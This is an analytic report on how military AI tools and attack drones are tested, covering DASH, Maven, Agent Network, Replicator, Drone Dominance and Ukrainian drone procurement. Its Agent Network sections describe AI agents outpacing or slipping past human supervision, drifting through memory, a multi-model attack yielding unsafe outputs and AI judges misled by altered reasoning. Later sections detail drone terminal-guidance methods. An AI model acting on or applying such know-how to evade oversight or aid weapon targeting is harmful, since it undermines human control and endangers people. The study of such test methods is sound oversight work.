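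A fair trial would give problems of equal difficulty to people alone, the program alone and people using the program. Judges would then decide which plans would work, without knowing where each plan came from.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The participants were air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. Software teams from companies and the Air Force built tools for them at events lasting about two weeks. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each experiment covered one, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The table also includes two rounds from 2026, one a combined version called MASH.

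| Event | Task | Teams and countries | Speed with AI | Number of options | Usable plans and errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Five teams; US and Canada | Seven times faster | Three times as many valid ones | Errors similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | Seven teams; US | 16 times faster | 30 times as many | Errors similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
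| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write complete plans | Seven teams; US, Canada and UK | Under one minute, against about 19 | No figure | Best tool 97% usable; people 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Seven teams; US, with four allies observing | Five or six tasks in the time of one | No figure | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Ambiguous problems with changing rules | Several companies; US | No figure | No figure | No figure |

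In April 2025, crews worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new AI software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official account, reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The crews had already practised when they used the AI, but practice alone is unlikely to explain so large a gain. The error figure measures the accuracy of the software's own answers, not how many mistakes the crews caught.

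The size of the speed gain in the July results depends heavily on what is counted. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that AI tools had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes, which makes the AI 400 times faster per plan. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team leads the experiments, told DefenseScoop that the gain was 16-fold. Neither explained the difference, but the larger figure includes some plans that Claude said would have failed. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, which makes them harder for a busy officer to notice.

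Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The tools ranked their solutions, so an officer would look only at the first few. The share of top-ranked solutions that were usable would therefore be more informative than the total, but the Air Force's accounts do not include that figure.

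Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, adds that one change to one tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This forecast is based on problems the developers had already seen, and they would need new ones to confirm it. As at the Army's Ivy exercises, developers sat beside the users, and some battle managers coached them through the simulation, so a crew new to the tools might have done worse.

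### Why the best tool beat the people

The September experiment produced the most striking result. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were usable, compared with 48% of those people wrote. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) gives several reasons for caution, most of them from Ohlund himself. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

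People and programs received the same instructions and weapons data, about 20 pages in all. But the company with the best score had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The people had no such help, and they often forgot or misremembered details. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of how an experienced staff would do with familiar data.

The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. Suppose seven tools each write 30 plans and are all right 85% of the time. There is a 29% chance that at least one tool will get 29 or more plans right, or about 97%. The Air Force did not publish the number of plans or the other tools' scores. If people wrote 25 plans and 12 were usable, their true success rate could plausibly be from 30% to 67%. Even with samples this small, chance probably would not explain the whole gap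 between people and the best tool, but unequal preparation might explain much of it.

Scoring is another weakness. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on the operators in July, but the official accounts do not report who judged the plans in September or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. Either could affect the result, because whether a plan is "tactically valid" is partly a matter of opinion.

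The scenarios resembled war in their time pressure and their mix of aircraft, ships, satellites and cyber operations. Their data and weather were less realistic. The data was an unclassified approximation of real data, and staff added weather by hand as closed airfields or delays. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operations and that writing plans was only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. DASH was closer to a discovery experiment than an operational test, and the Air Force uses its findings to decide what software to ask for.

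### Linking the tools

Canada and Britain joined a larger closing event in November 2025, according to The Watch's *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026). The following May, MASH linked the three DASH tasks so that one company's output became another's input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that passed data between the tools. This should let the Air Force replace one tool without replacing the others.

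Errors can build up when tools are linked, as with the algorithms in the AUKUS trials. If the tool that scored 70% in July 2025 passed its output to the one that scored 97% in September, and their errors were independent, about 68% of plans would be right at both steps.

One battle manager said that a week earlier the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, and that it could now do five or six in that time. By then the crew had practised for a week, and developers sitting behind them had been changing the software. The operators were also evaluating the tools they were helping to improve. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way but early trends resembled the previous results.

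In July 2026 the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the simulation and set problems with no perfect answer, which made the exercise more like real command but harder to score. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software measured each run in real time, so crews and developers could see immediately whether a tool had helped. Software can time a decision automatically, but testers need experienced officers to compare two reasonable plans, preferably without knowing the source of each.

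### How Maven came into use

Maven has gone much further than the DASH tools, because US forces already use it in war. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into a system that uses software from the US company Palantir to combine data from many sources and help staff choose targets. Two series of exercises helped bring it into headquarters.

US Northern Command started the Global Information Dominance Experiments in 2020 to test whether software could combine information from several regions and warn of threats earlier. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office revived the series in 2023 and ran it several times a year with headquarters around the world. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps also began the Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2020. Soldiers used Maven to find targets in satellite images, then fired live weapons at them. The corps repeated the exercise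 regularly, so engineers could change the software and try it again with the people who had complained about it. In February 2024, US Central Command used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

Bloomberg reported that month that people in the corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. A targeting officer estimated that Maven raised the number of targets that could be approved in an hour from 30 to 80. At that rate, the person checking has 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes, and has to make up for Maven's lower accuracy in that time.

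### Three minutes in Morocco

CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) reports an even larger gain from African Lion 2026, a US-led exercise with 30 partner countries. Staff in Agadir used Maven to direct forces hundreds of miles away in the Moroccan desert. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said they had made one decision in three minutes that "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. A person then approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

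The claim describes one decision in one drill. The older time is an officer's estimate, not a time measured in the same drill with older equipment. It is unclear when timing began. If it began when a possible target appeared on the screen, the three minutes exclude the search. Like NATO's goal for faster targeting, the figure does not separate the approving officer's thinking time from the rest.

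The account also omits how many wrong targets Maven suggested, how many real ones it missed, and whether anyone rejected a suggestion. Exercise organisers can count all of these because they know what is on the range.

They could also test the human check by planting false targets in the queue, such as a farm truck labelled as a rocket launcher. By the failure-rate bound, 29 correct rejections out of 29 would rule out a miss rate above 10%. Giving some officers three minutes and others 30 would show how many more mistakes officers make when they have less time.

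Military and industry sources told CBS News that staff question Maven in plain English through Claude, a language model from Anthropic. A language model can summarise correct data wrongly, so earlier tests of how well Maven recognises vehicles would not cover the whole system.

### Agent Network and its promise of testing

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing which sources to consult and which tools to use. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to give commanders a shared network of such agents. The Department of War (the administration's new name for the Department of Defense) says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the Pentagon's digital and AI office is in charge. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses are military decision-making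 and predictive targeting, with people in supervisory roles. Tucker (2026) reports in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that the project aims to offer new target options "within seconds", but that concerns persist about the agents' power and governance.

The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence could support such a promise. It collects 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions behind the methods, in four groups. It argues that AI agents weaken all eight.

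| Group | What ordinary tests assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into types and sample each type | Invent new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | Testers know what information the system will receive | Choose its own sources |
| Specifiability | The system's connections stay fixed | Add tools or other agents after approval |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent samples of one stable process | Let a small early difference change every later step |
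| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Behave differently because of what it remembers |
| Stability | The goal stays fixed | Reorder its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help predict the whole | Pass errors to other agents in ordinary language |
| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and stop it in time | Act too quickly or obscurely for the operator to follow |

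For example, an agent might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas and then, an hour before the main attack, propose moving the unit that protects it. Both are "unit reassignments", so testers who sample one case of each type might test only the harmless one.

In an assurance case, this problem affects the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The test results may be accurate, but they no longer show how the system will behave in service. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods and ran no tests of their own. They used only public documents, so classified programmes may already have addressed some of the weaknesses.

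### An agent on watch at sea

In one of the study's five command scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of the vessels and aircraft around a naval task group. It decides which radars, aircraft and sonars to query, and it keeps its memory when one officer hands over to the next. A fictional example set at night shows how this could go wrong.

At 2 a.m. a radar detects a small, slow vessel. The agent guesses that it is a fishing boat and stores the guess. At 4 a.m. a new officer takes over and sees a fishing boat on the map, with no sign that the label is unconfirmed. The agent treats the question as settled and does not ask an aircraft to look. By 5 a.m. it has used the same guess to label two more vessels. The software is the version that passed its tests, so nothing triggers a retest, but the agent is relying on a memory that no tester has seen. An hour-long simulation, like those in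 DASH, would have ended before the problem appeared.

Clearing the agent's memory at every handover would restore the tested condition but would also remove much of the agent's value. As an alternative, the study describes keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly giving it and the agent at sea the same information. Suppose two fresh copies disagree on 5% of cases through random variation alone, but the agent at sea disagrees with the frozen copy on 12 of 100 cases. If the cases are independent, random variation would produce 12 or more disagreements less than 1% of the time.

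The agent may have learned something true about local fishing boats, so the difference is not necessarily a fault. To find the cause, testers can replay the night with the 2 a.m. guess removed from memory. If the guess was wrong, that entry, the two later labels and any plan that depends on those labels must all be corrected before someone acts on the plan.

### Claims that testers can still support

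Richard and colleagues conclude that the public evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They set out ten narrower claims that testers might support as methods mature. Three concern what the agent may do: that its role has clear limits, that testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right, and that software checks the most dangerous actions against fixed rules before they happen. The naval agent, for instance, might have permission to update the map in one sea area but not to send a target to a weapon.

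Three more claims concern change over time, namely that testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation, find its cause and correct it. The last four apply to groups of agents. Testers must measure how the group differs from its individual agents, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their source and detect new behaviour that no single agent shows. In one experiment the study cites, an attacker got unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two AI models, each of which had complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

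Some of the proposed methods have serious weaknesses. One method is to define the conditions in which a system may operate, as carmakers do for self-driving cars by road type, speed and weather, but an enemy will try to push a command system outside any such limits. Another is to use a second AI to judge an agent's steps, since people cannot read thousands of them. But research cited in the study found that changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions could raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider AI judges better suited to exploring and sorting cases than to certifying a system.

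### Why approval has to expire

The study treats fielding as "a continuing act" because an agent can change without an update and some evidence can come only from real use. An approval would have an expiry date and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A measured change in behaviour or a new agent in the group could reopen the decision before that date. Parts of this approach have precedents. US medical regulators, for example, can approve a limited range of changes to a device in advance.

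Under this approach, a commander might lose a useful tool in the middle of a campaign, and officials under pressure might renew every approval without looking closely. Richard and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change should lead to retesting or withdrawal. The threshold would need to be low enough to catch real faults without interrupting operations for harmless variation.

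The study identifies human supervision as the largest gap but does not assess how to test it, because that requires experiments with people and a stable measure of the agent's performance. In another scenario, an agent proposes new tasks for military units faster than officers can examine them. If the officers approve almost everything, the agent may be very good, or the officers may have stopped checking. The study recommends recording each rejection and the reason for it, which would at least show whether any officers are still exercising judgement.

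## Replicator and Drone Dominance, where trials lead to bulk purchases

Most trials do not lead straight to a large order. Since 2023 the Pentagon has tried to change this for cheap drones through two programs. Under Replicator, it set a deadline for fielding thousands of them. Under Drone Dominance, it promises to buy the drones that do best in a series of contests.

### Replicator's two-year deadline

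Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 as an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to risk losing them, and their numbers would help offset China's advantage in ships and missiles.

Hicks announced the goal before anyone had chosen the systems. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is an insiders' account of how they were chosen (Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter). Regional commands said what they needed, the armed services nominated systems, and a committee led by Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff oversaw the choice. These steps usually take one to two years in sequence, but the Replicator teams worked on them in parallel, with a deadline in December. Some commands proposed systems they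 had already tried in pilot projects, while some service leaders wanted more market research first.

The Pentagon, citing security, has named only some of the systems it chose, so outsiders cannot tell how much testing each one had before selection. The named systems include the Switchblade 600 attack drone and the Altius-600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

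By the August 2025 deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems instead of the thousands planned. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, The Washington Times (2025) reported. In *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025), T.S. Allen, who had directed the effort until a few months earlier, said the goal had been on track at that point. Thousands more systems were on contract, officials told MeriTalk, but had not yet reached troops.

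Public explanations for the shortfall are mostly general. The defence analyst Bill Greenwalt had warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system could not move that fast except in very limited circumstances. Hicks and Sherman write that Chinese competitors had crowded out the American small-drone industry and that the first year's money had to come from existing budgets. Responsible Statecraft reported continuing technical problems.

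The Congressional Research Service asked whether the chosen systems could fly far enough, and in bad enough weather, to be useful in the Pacific. If their range is too short, delivering more of them would not help. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an investigation into these matters in July 2024, and it was still under way in January 2026.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

By November 2025, Replicator had moved to the new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), part of US Special Operations Command. The group had less than two years to deliver, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the radio station WJBC. In *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, the group's director, Marks (2026), told senators that engineers worked beside operators and "stress-tested" equipment to find its limits.

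Marks gave no trial results or total budget in public. Senator Mark Kelly asked who had validated LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that US forces had just used against Iran, and what human oversight it had. Marks offered a classified briefing. The public therefore has a description of DAWG's methods but no evidence of how well they work.

Joint Interagency Task Force 401 took over the counter-drone half of Replicator. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon picks finalists for Replicator 2 counter-drone demo* that companies would first show their equipment at Falcon Peak, a military exercise. The Pentagon announced its first purchase for this half of the programme in January 2026.

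### A contest with orders as prizes

The Pentagon launched Drone Dominance in December 2025 with $1.1 billion and a plan for four contests, called Gauntlets, about six months apart. The program focuses on small one-way attack drones that a pilot steers using video from the drone's camera. The table shows results so far and plans for later phases.

| Phase | Dates | Companies competing | Companies chosen | Drones to order | Target price |
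|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | February–March 2026 | 25 invited | 11 (12 planned) | 30,000 | $5,000 |
| II | June qualifier; August 2026 final | 49, then 19 | 9 | About 60,000 | Lower than in phase I |
| II.5 (bombers) | From October 2026 | – | – | – | – |
| III | Spring 2027 | Open to new entrants | Fewer | More | Lower again |
| IV | Autumn 2027 | Open to new entrants | About 3–5 | Up to 150,000 | About $2,000–3,000 |

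The targets have changed. Flying's *25 Manufacturers to Compete in Pentagon’s $150M Drone Dominance ‘Gauntlet’* gave an early total of about 340,000 drones, but West and Metz (2026), in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, promised "over 200,000" by January 2028. Travis Metz, the programme's manager, told senators in March 2026 that the price should end below $2,000. A press release reprinted in Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* put the final price at about $3,000. Either price would be far below the $30,000 to $40,000 the Pentagon had been paying for small drones of this type.

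The Pentagon posts quantities and prices in advance, so a company can raise money for a factory on the prospect of an order. The Pentagon risks little at first, since Phase I was to use only 14% of the budget and the lowest-ranked winner's order of 1,500 drones would cost at most $7.5 million. If troops dislike that drone, the Pentagon can drop it before placing larger orders. A company that loses can return six months later with a better design.

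### Two weeks at Fort Benning

The first Gauntlet took place in Georgia, with about 100 people from the Army, Marine Corps and special operations forces. The operators were experienced pilots, but most of the drones were new to them. Metz testified in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) that they had two hours of training on each one. The short training was meant to show whether ordinary troops could learn to use a new drone quickly.

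In the long-range task, operators attacked stationary targets up to ten kilometres away, first with one drone and then with several in the air at once. In the urban task, they searched for a target among buildings. Some runs required them to fly a drone one room deep into a building, according to Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat*. In an optional task with live warheads, the companies' own pilots flew the drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* reports that evaluators recorded accuracy, set-up time and the time taken to find the target.

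Operators also rated each drone, and the final score included the company's ability to manufacture it. Metz said answers to one question, "Would you take this drone to battle?", correlated with every other measure. That is encouraging, but operators who have just hit a target will naturally think well of the drone, so their answers are not fully independent evidence.

Skycutter, a British company working with the Ukrainian firm SkyFall, came first with 99.3 points out of 100. Neros, from California, scored 87.5 and Napatree 80.3. The six lowest-ranked winners scored between 70 and 72.9. Several companies that ranked well on the missions missed the final list, as did Performance Drone Works, which rated highly for production. Officials called the ranking a "snapshot" and warned that they were not always comparing like with like, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard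 for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

Metz told senators in March that units would receive all 30,000 drones within five months. Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) reported in June that the public leaderboard showed orders for only 20,000. Neros had shipped all 2,400 of its drones, while the other nine companies with contracts had shipped about 560 combined.

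Officials said that month that they had ordered 30,000. Tech Times attributed the gap to Napatree not yet having a contract, but this can explain only part of it, because no company's initial order exceeded 2,500. Whichever total is right, a good score in Georgia did not mean that a company could deliver on time.

### A harder second round

For phase II, the Pentagon added a qualifier in Michigan, where 49 companies brought 79 designs. The final in Colorado had separate contests for "deep strike" against targets 15 kilometres away and for "close quarters battle". Operators repeated part of each run after dark. ExecutiveGov's *Drone Dominance Program Selects Top 5 for 60,000-Drone Order* reports that each company also had to deliver 120 drones with weapon payloads in about five weeks.

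Perennial Autonomy won the deep-strike contest and Neros won the close-quarters contest. Perennial Autonomy received orders for 8,000 drones and Neros for 14,000, according to Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026). The next round, for drones that drop bombs, was due to begin in October.

Of the 11 companies chosen in phase I, only Neros, Skycutter and ModalAI won again six months later, when the missions were harder and the Pentagon planned to exclude Chinese motors and batteries. Skycutter fell to fourth in deep strike. Three other winners, Swarm Defense Technologies, Vector and XTEND, had not been chosen in phase I. This turnover suggests that the contests let the Pentagon change suppliers cheaply.

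Officials also cited a large improvement in range. They said that only 24% of drones reached ten kilometres in the first Gauntlet, while all 11 designs in the long-distance contest reached 15 kilometres in the second (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). The qualifier had already removed many weaker designs, so the comparison overstates how much the industry improved.

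It is also unclear whether the 24% refers to companies or attempts. Six of the 25 invited companies is exactly 24%. If officials meant companies, at least five of the 11 winners qualified for orders with a drone that never reached ten kilometres. If they meant attempts, the two figures are not comparable, because a design that succeeds on 24% of attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

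### What a score can support

The first Gauntlet had about 800 flights, or 32 per company on average. If all 32 succeeded, that would rule out only failure rates above 9%. Metz described four types of mission, and an equal split would give each type eight flights, enough to rule out only rates above 31%. The second Gauntlet had 1,858 flights, or 81 per design on average. If none of the 81 had failed, that would rule out overall failure rates above about 4%. Metz said companies modified their systems during the first event, which makes its bounds even weaker.

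The rankings are uncertain too. Suppose two drones each have a 60% chance of hitting the target on any flight. After 32 flights each, their totals would differ by at least four hits over a third of the time. Luck could therefore have affected the order of the lower-ranked winners, whose scores were close, and the highest scores probably benefited from the selection effect.

The first round did not include deliberate jamming, according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. Georgia's pine trees did weaken radio signals, which helped Skycutter's winning drone because it received commands through a fibre-optic cable. Flying among trees is a poor test of how a drone would perform against an enemy who searches for its frequency to jam it, although the cable should also resist jamming. Accounts differ on whether the ranked missions included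 night flights.

In the second round, Task Force 401 was supposed to try to bring down the drones. ExecutiveGov describes counter-drone systems in "separate lanes". If the main missions took place without them, a drone could have reached 15 kilometres in one test and survived jamming in another without doing both in the same test. The Pentagon has not published the share of drones lost to jamming. Weather varied during the first event but was not a controlled variable, and the plans leave tests with extreme heat, extreme cold and moving targets to phases III and IV.

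The scores mostly measured how well a person could fly the drone, along with the quality of its radio link, controls and manufacturing. Some drones could recognise a target and guide themselves over the last 100 metres or so. Neros's winning drone in the second round flies itself to a target that the operator has selected, which makes it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions. Metz said many successful attacks in the first round used some kind of automatic guidance, but the ranking does not separate the guidance's contribution from the pilot's. Testers could separate the two by having the same pilots fly the same drone with the guidance on and off. They would also need to place decoys and friendly vehicles near the target to learn how often the guidance picks the wrong object.

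### Buying before testing is complete

The main argument for buying early is that waiting also does harm. Troops cannot learn to fight with drones they do not have, and manufacturers do not expand their factories without orders. Ukraine built about 4.4 million drones of this size in 2025, Metz said. Senator Jeanne Shaheen objected that even a contest every six months was slow, because Ukrainian companies revised their designs every two weeks. A multi-year test programme might approve a drone only after the enemy had learned to stop it.

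The mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan are a precedent. The Government Accountability Office judged this approach a success in 2009, even though production, testing and fielding overlapped. It credited proven technology and minimal requirements. Hicks and Sherman, who cite the verdict, put casualties in the trucks at about 75% below those in Humvees. But they note that the trucks did not use emerging technology, and the Marine Corps manager of the programme said most other programmes could not count on the nearly unlimited budget it had.

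The precedent applies better to a drone's frame and motors than to its guidance software. Ukraine has used similar airframes in enormous numbers, but Metz told senators that some companies may retrain their AI models every night or every week. The drones that troops receive could then behave differently from the ones that flew in the contest. A bulk order also multiplies any fault the contest missed. If one drone in 20 has a defective fuse, soldiers would have to handle 700 defective drones from an order of 14,000.

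Hicks rejected the comparison with programmes that build fighter jets before finishing the design, a practice auditors and Congress have long criticised. Cheap drones make mistakes easier to correct, because the Pentagon can use up a poor batch in training instead of rebuilding it. Drone Dominance also has the repeated tests and user feedback that the Government Accountability Office in 2025 found missing from most Pentagon acquisition policies. Its weakness is a lack of independence, because the programme that runs the contests also places the orders, and the Pentagon has cut its independent operational test office.

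Training could fill some of the gaps. Metz expected about 17 units to use most of the first 30,000 drones within months. If they recorded the result of one flight for every ten drones, they would have 3,000 results, more than both Gauntlets combined. Each record would need to include the software version, the weather and any jamming, and units would have to report drones that never took off as well as those that missed.

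## Testing autonomous weapons in the war in Ukraine

Ukraine collects records of this kind in combat and uses them to decide which drones to buy. It has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, and this experience made its forces useful for playing the enemy at REPMUS and advising NATO's LCI-X. Some drones in Ukraine are used against a real opponent after little more than a check of their documents, whereas a weapon normally has to pass every other stage of testing first.

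### How a drone reaches the front

Before the state buys a drone through its main channels, the defence ministry normally has to codify it, which means approving the model and registering it for military supply. This once involved studying paperwork, running tests and establishing what the armed forces needed. In 2023 the ministry called the resulting delay "unacceptable" in wartime, according to Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Ministry announces introduction of simplified procedure for admission to operation* reports that simplified rules let officials admit a drone after a joint test, or after only studying the performance its manufacturer declared. Codification takes ten days if the documents are complete, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*.

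The Ukrainian government again loosened its rules for codifying military products on 2 March 2026. Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, and the state no longer has to confirm that it needs a product, according to the law firm Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. For drones and short-range jammers, a quality certificate from the manufacturer replaces the state's own checks. Manufacturers therefore supply most of the evidence that their products work, and troops find out whether the products perform as claimed. Ivan Havryliuk, a defence official, said that only a portion of Ukraine's drones were as effective as required, according to Odessa Journal.

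Some drones are tested on a range before they are used in combat. Brave1, a government-backed organisation that connects weapon developers with military units and funding, runs these tests with Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and uses a different method for each class of drone. In one trial, eight manufacturers flew a new type of small attack drone up to 25 kilometres and attacked targets under several kinds of jamming. The ministry's *Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials* states that some models completed all the tests, but not how many. If a drone does well, officials start work on a contract.

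New designs next go to units for testing in combat. Under an order from early 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reserves 20% of its drone budget for these designs. The other 80% goes to drones with a proven record, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence changes approach to drone procurement*. dev.ua's *Brave1 experimental unit will be able to purchase drones and NRCs* reports that Brave1 also has an experimental unit, NEXT, which can buy new technology without a competition.

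Repeat orders depend on a rating that combines data from several digital systems. One of them, ePoints, gives units points for confirmed hits. Units can spend these points on equipment in an online shop, Brave1 Market, where they also leave reviews for the manufacturers. More than 1,500 units can buy equipment themselves, and an order takes seven days or less on average, according to Columbia SIPA (2026). Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (2026) reported that units had used points to buy over 181,000 items since the start of the year.

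The rating is meant to correct a weakness in the earlier system. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had found that officials did not properly consider how products performed in battle when deciding what to buy (NACP, 2026).

Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency says units can also spend their points on some small drones that the defence ministry has not codified, so these drones can reach combat before they are approved. In April 2026 the government adopted a new procedure to stop the "unsystematic and uncontrolled arrival" of new products in combat units, according to NACP's *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026).

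In July 2025, Ukraine's Brave1 program began inviting foreign companies to have their weapons tested at the front through a scheme called Test in Ukraine. A company sends its product and trains the users online, and Ukrainian forces then test it and report back, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*. Kohanets (2025), in *Ukraine’s Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms*, counted 45 applications within the first month. By May 2026, hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests, some of them in battle, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next Generation Drone Warfare*.

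### Guidance for the last few hundred metres

The radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot often fails just before impact. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. At 25 metres per second, a drone needs 12 seconds to cross 300 metres. A truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 120 metres in that time, so a drone that keeps flying straight will probably miss it.

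Terminal guidance, which Ukrainians call last-mile navigation, takes over for this final stretch and runs on a small computer attached to the drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a camera and computer module that costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flies to the area, finds a vehicle in the video and flips a switch while the link still works. The software puts a box around the vehicle. One algorithm finds the vehicle again in each new image, another steers the drone, and a neural network keeps correcting the edges of the box.

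To steer, software of this kind has to turn a position in the image into a direction. If the vehicle is x pixels from the centre of the image and the camera's focal length is f pixels, the vehicle lies at an angle of

arctan(x / f)

from the direction in which the camera points. With f at 500 and x at 100, the angle is about 11 degrees. By repeating this measurement many times a second, the drone can follow a moving vehicle without a radio link or satellite navigation. But if smoke hides the vehicle or a similar one passes in front of it, the software may follow the wrong object, and a pilot without a link cannot correct it.

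Another widely used system, VGI-9, adds a mode that holds the drone's altitude, speed and direction. The pilot can use this mode to cross a jammed area before choosing a target on the other side. VGI-9 can usually reach a tank but cannot reliably hit a particular weak spot on it.

These systems are only semi-autonomous, because a person selects the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* also treats terminal guidance as a limited use of machine learning. Some products are more autonomous. CSIS reports that software from the Ukrainian company ZIR detects targets by itself and can lock on to them from a kilometre away, and that the company wants its drones to eventually find and attack targets unaided.

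Ukraine introduced AI guidance for drones quickly. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it acquired that year. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

The first large comparison of these systems under identical conditions came only in 2026, when troops were already using more than 70 AI systems to attack targets. In the test, described in the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, drones from seven companies had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six companies passed, and officials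 recommended their products for purchase.

Unlike the rankings in Drone Dominance, this test separated the guidance from the pilot's skill in the final approach. But three attempts are very few. If a system hits with probability p, its chance of passing is

3p² − 2p³

so one that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits only 30% of the time still passes 22% of the time. If all seven systems had hit half the time, there would have been only a 6% chance that six or more would pass. The result is therefore fair evidence that the group as a whole does better than that, but weak evidence about any one product. The ministry did not mention decoys or civilian vehicles near the target.

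### How much guidance helps

The best-known figures for combat come from CSIS, which interviewed Ukrainian military officials, drone operators and manufacturers.

| Type of attack | Reported success rate | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Most missions with small, cheap drones | 10–15% | Front-line operators |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
| Before autonomous navigation | 10–20% | Several military organisations and companies |
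| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Several military organisations and companies |

CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, but its own ranges imply a gain of 3.5 to 8 times. For highly skilled pilots, the gain would be only 1.4 to 2.7 times. If commanders gave the first guidance modules to their best pilots, some of the apparent benefit came from the pilots' skill.

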